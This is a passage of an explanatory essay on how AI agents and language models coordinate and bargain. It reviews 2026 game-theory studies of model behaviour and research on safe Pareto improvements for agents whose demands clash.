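An agent that can read another agent's program can check what it would otherwise only expect. This doesn't help if the two developers have already chosen different programs. In the earlier example, two people delegated the choice of a meeting time to programs that could read each other perfectly, and the two people still failed to meet. Reading may also be difficult in practice, because in current machine learning an agent's priors and decision rules may be only implicit in what it has learned, with no line of code that states them.

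### Shared training data

Language models give a better reason for optimism about coordination than the agents of 2021 did. Different developers train them on much of the same text, including the same game theory textbooks, so they may reach the same answers without agreeing in advance. Several studies from 2026 are relevant to this possibility.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Coordination scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85, with no systematic difference between developers. Affonso attributes this similarity to the logical and mathematical content in the models' training data. That is plausible, but the study did not test it by varying the training data. The score also combines results from battles of the sexes and stag hunts with results from matching pennies,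 in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching.

When models played each other, their demands in bargaining games ranged from 32% to 51% of the total. Demands this modest rarely add up to more than the total, but a player gets only what it asks for. Anthropic's models demanded between 32% and 41% in the demand game. Two agents that always made demands in this range would never fail to agree, but they would leave between 18% and 36% of the money unclaimed. The Nash solution for two risk-neutral players is an even split, so these models avoided conflict but did not reach the agreement that the theory selects. An agent at the top of the overall range, demanding 51%, would get nothing from one that demands half.

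Other behaviour varied much more. Cooperation in games such as the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over successive generations, it fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. How much a model cooperated did not predict how much it demanded, so bargaining may be more stable than cooperation. But a developer who knew what to expect from one version of an opponent could be badly wrong about the next.

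Models have more trouble matching each other when they prefer to match in different ways. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios with the structure of simple two-player games. In pure coordination games, where both players want the same outcome, the average score was 0.80. In the battle of the sexes, where the players want to match but prefer different outcomes, it was 0.47, and no model scored above 0.68. The average model did no better there than two players tossing coins, who would match half the time.

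Schelling's focal points could also help agents agree, since models with similar training might find the same options salient. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in which the aim was to pick the same answer as an unknown partner. The models they analysed most closely did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. There, people drew on shared culture, while the models tended to pick whatever was in the middle. Models from the same family matched each other more often. When told to choose the most culturally relevant option, the models scored at the human level or above, so a simple shared instruction can help a good deal.

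When Aharon and colleagues set GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to think for longer, it matched no more often and sometimes less. It often wrote an elaborate justification and then used an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option in a randomly ordered list. Longer reasoning would not be expected to help if the options differ only in salience, because there is nothing further to deduce. The finding also fits their proof that two players who find different equilibria most salient may have no focal point in common.

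They also had models play a bargaining game against recorded human play. Discs of different values lie on a board, and each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If the assignments agree, that player gets the disc's value, and otherwise both lose a fifth of it. GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a cooperative player, and the people paired with it earned 32.0 points on average, against 18.8 for those paired with a smaller version. Both versions earned about 28.5 points themselves. Again, more reasoning did not improve the payoffs.

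These results show how models play by default, when no owner profits from a better deal. Affonso planned to test how the models respond to different goals but did not run those conditions at scale. Only 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, while the more capable models faced fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination. Aharon and colleagues told GPT-oss-120B to be greedy, and it earned 27.3 points, slightly less than without the instruction. But an instruction is a weak substitute for training an agent on its owner's profits. An agent trained that way would soon learn to demand 0.65 from an opponent who always demands 0.35.

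### No gain from another theory

If every other agent demands its share of the Nash solution, a developer loses by building an agent that demands anything else, because the Nash solution is a strict equilibrium. This supports the last premise, but the same argument applies to any other efficient division. It explains why developers would keep using a theory once everyone had adopted it, but not why they would adopt it.

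Before then, a developer can gain by building an agent that won't switch goals. Stastny and colleagues built agents that accept several goals and switch when they notice that the opponent is pursuing another acceptable one. Pairs of these flexible agents failed to coordinate only when they had no goal in common. But when a flexible agent meets a rigid one, they always end up with the rigid agent's goal.

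Their earlier draft describes a similar arrangement in which agents announce the goals they would accept before playing the concert game. If the lists overlap, the agents pick a shared goal at random, and otherwise they fall back on a default. The payoffs are approximately:

| | Player 2 accepts either goal | Player 2 insists on equality |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts either goal | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
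| Player 1 insists on the largest total | 4, 1 | 1, 0.3 |

Each player gains by choosing a stubborn agent if the other chooses a flexible one, but both do badly if both agents are stubborn. The choice of agent is therefore another game with two strict equilibria, one for each player's favourite goal.

If one developer visibly commits to a theory before the other chooses, the second does best to adopt the same theory. Torges points out that a close race removes the first mover's advantage, because neither developer sees the other's choice in time. Frequent new releases may also tempt a developer to hold out for a while, hoping the other will switch theories in its next version.

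Torges thinks that today's developers are better placed to agree than their more capable successors would be, because they do not yet know which theory will favour them but can already see that a conflict would be damaging. This uncertainty makes choosing a theory more like a pure coordination problem. It would help less between two companies that already know which side of the market their agents will represent.

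### Limiting the damage

Two agents that can make binding commitments might each lock in a demand for 60% of what they are dividing before noticing that the other has done the same. DiGiovanni gives this example in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* and proposes to reduce the harm from such clashes without deciding who should have given way. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have played without it.

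Suppose two agents are negotiating over the values of a future system. One always demands half the influence. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Neither lowers its demand, but they can agree in advance that if their demands clash, they will compete for control without the device. Both then do better in a clash than they would if the device were set off, and nothing changes if their demands are compatible. They can make this agreement without agreeing on whether half or 80% is fair.

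This arrangement works only if the agents' demands stay the same. If conflict becomes less harmful, each agent may demand more, which makes conflict more likely. An agent therefore has reason to accept the arrangement only if it can trust the other not to bargain harder as a result.

#### A guarantee for programs that read each other

DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, programs that can read each other's code have an incentive to limit the damage in this way. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are the two people's favourite slots, each worth 3 to the person who prefers it and 1 to the other. The theorem therefore guarantees each person at least 1, the least that either gets in an efficient outcome.

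Each program can list the outcomes it would accept after a clash. Person 1's program adds every outcome that gives person 2 exactly 1 and person 1 at least 1. This is safe for person 1 because person 2 gets no more from these outcomes than from giving in at the start, and so has no reason to seek a clash. Person 2's program does the reverse. The two lists then overlap at the third slot, where each person gets 1 instead of nothing.

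The programs may do no better than this. Someone who is confident enough of getting 3 may refuse to settle for an outcome in between, so some beliefs leave both people with 1. When two players divide money and get nothing if they disagree, the guarantee doesn't help, because a player can get nothing even in an efficient division. It helps when conflict would be worse than surrender, as with the doomsday device.

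The result also assumes that each player is certain the others won't punish it for offering to renegotiate, and that the programs can verify how the others would have behaved in other circumstances. In a later agenda, DiGiovanni identifies a flaw in the main algorithm. The algorithm offers its fallback to any opponent that uses the same kind of program, so an opponent has little to lose by demanding more. Making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but DiGiovanni has not yet confirmed it formally.

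#### When do such improvements exist?

In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) call equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem" and ask what one can conclude without solving it. They typically assume that players never use strictly dominated strategies, and that two games lead to the same play if they differ only in their labels and in the units and zero points of utility. If every outcome of one game is better for both players than the matching outcome of another, the players should prefer the first game, whichever equilibrium they would have reached. Checking whether such a preference follows from an arbitrary list of assumptions of this kind is co-NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. For the most natural assumptions, they found a fast method.

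Agents also need a way to switch to the better game. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) considers promises that the other side can check by watching the play. For instance, players can promise not to use certain actions. They can also play a token game, in which they announce moves that mean nothing in themselves and promise to settle the real game according to the result.

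In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) later added payments between the players. One of their examples is a version of Chicken. If both players dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never do this voluntarily, but it creates the largest total payoff, which the players can share.

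They agree to play a token game in which every payoff moves halfway towards 5. For example, if only one player dares, player 2 concedes in the real game and the players divide the 8, with 5 going to the daring player and 3 to the other. All the differences between payoffs halve, so anyone who would have dared before should still dare.

If both players dare, each must get −2 on average. They achieve this with a lottery in which they actually crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. They cannot just agree never to crash, because daring would then be less dangerous and they might play differently.

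Payments do not help two risk-neutral players in the ordinary demand game. The efficient divisions already use all the money, so raising one player's payoff at any of them would lower the other's. If neither player is to lose, the payoffs at these divisions must stay the same. Each player's new payoff must also be a linear function of the old one, and a linear function that leaves two values unchanged leaves them all unchanged, so the players would still get nothing if their demands clashed. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that letting players destroy money can create new improvements in some other games, but it does not help here, for the same reason.

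An outside party can solve this by buying the right to whatever the players' demands would have wasted, which the players promise to hand over. Suppose a clash would waste one unit of money, and the buyer thinks there is a 10% chance of a clash and that nothing will go unclaimed otherwise. The right is then worth 0.1. The two players split that price, so each gains 0.05 whatever they go on to demand. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such a sale is possible in almost any game in which the players' total payoff can vary. The buyer must have no influence on the players, and the players should not learn the price until they have made their demands, since it would reveal how likely the buyer thought they were to clash.

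#### Choosing among the improvements

There is usually more than one way to make both players better off. In the meeting example, the people could respond to a clash by taking the third slot, tossing a fair coin between their favourites, or tossing a weighted one. If each program accepts only one remedy and those remedies differ, the original clash remains.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld treat this choice as a bargaining problem in which the possible improvements are the agreements and playing the original game is the disagreement point. They compared several methods on randomly generated games with three to nine actions per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Token games with payments produced improvements much more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. But payments also tended to make the choice among improvements harder, because they let the players transfer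 gains to each other.
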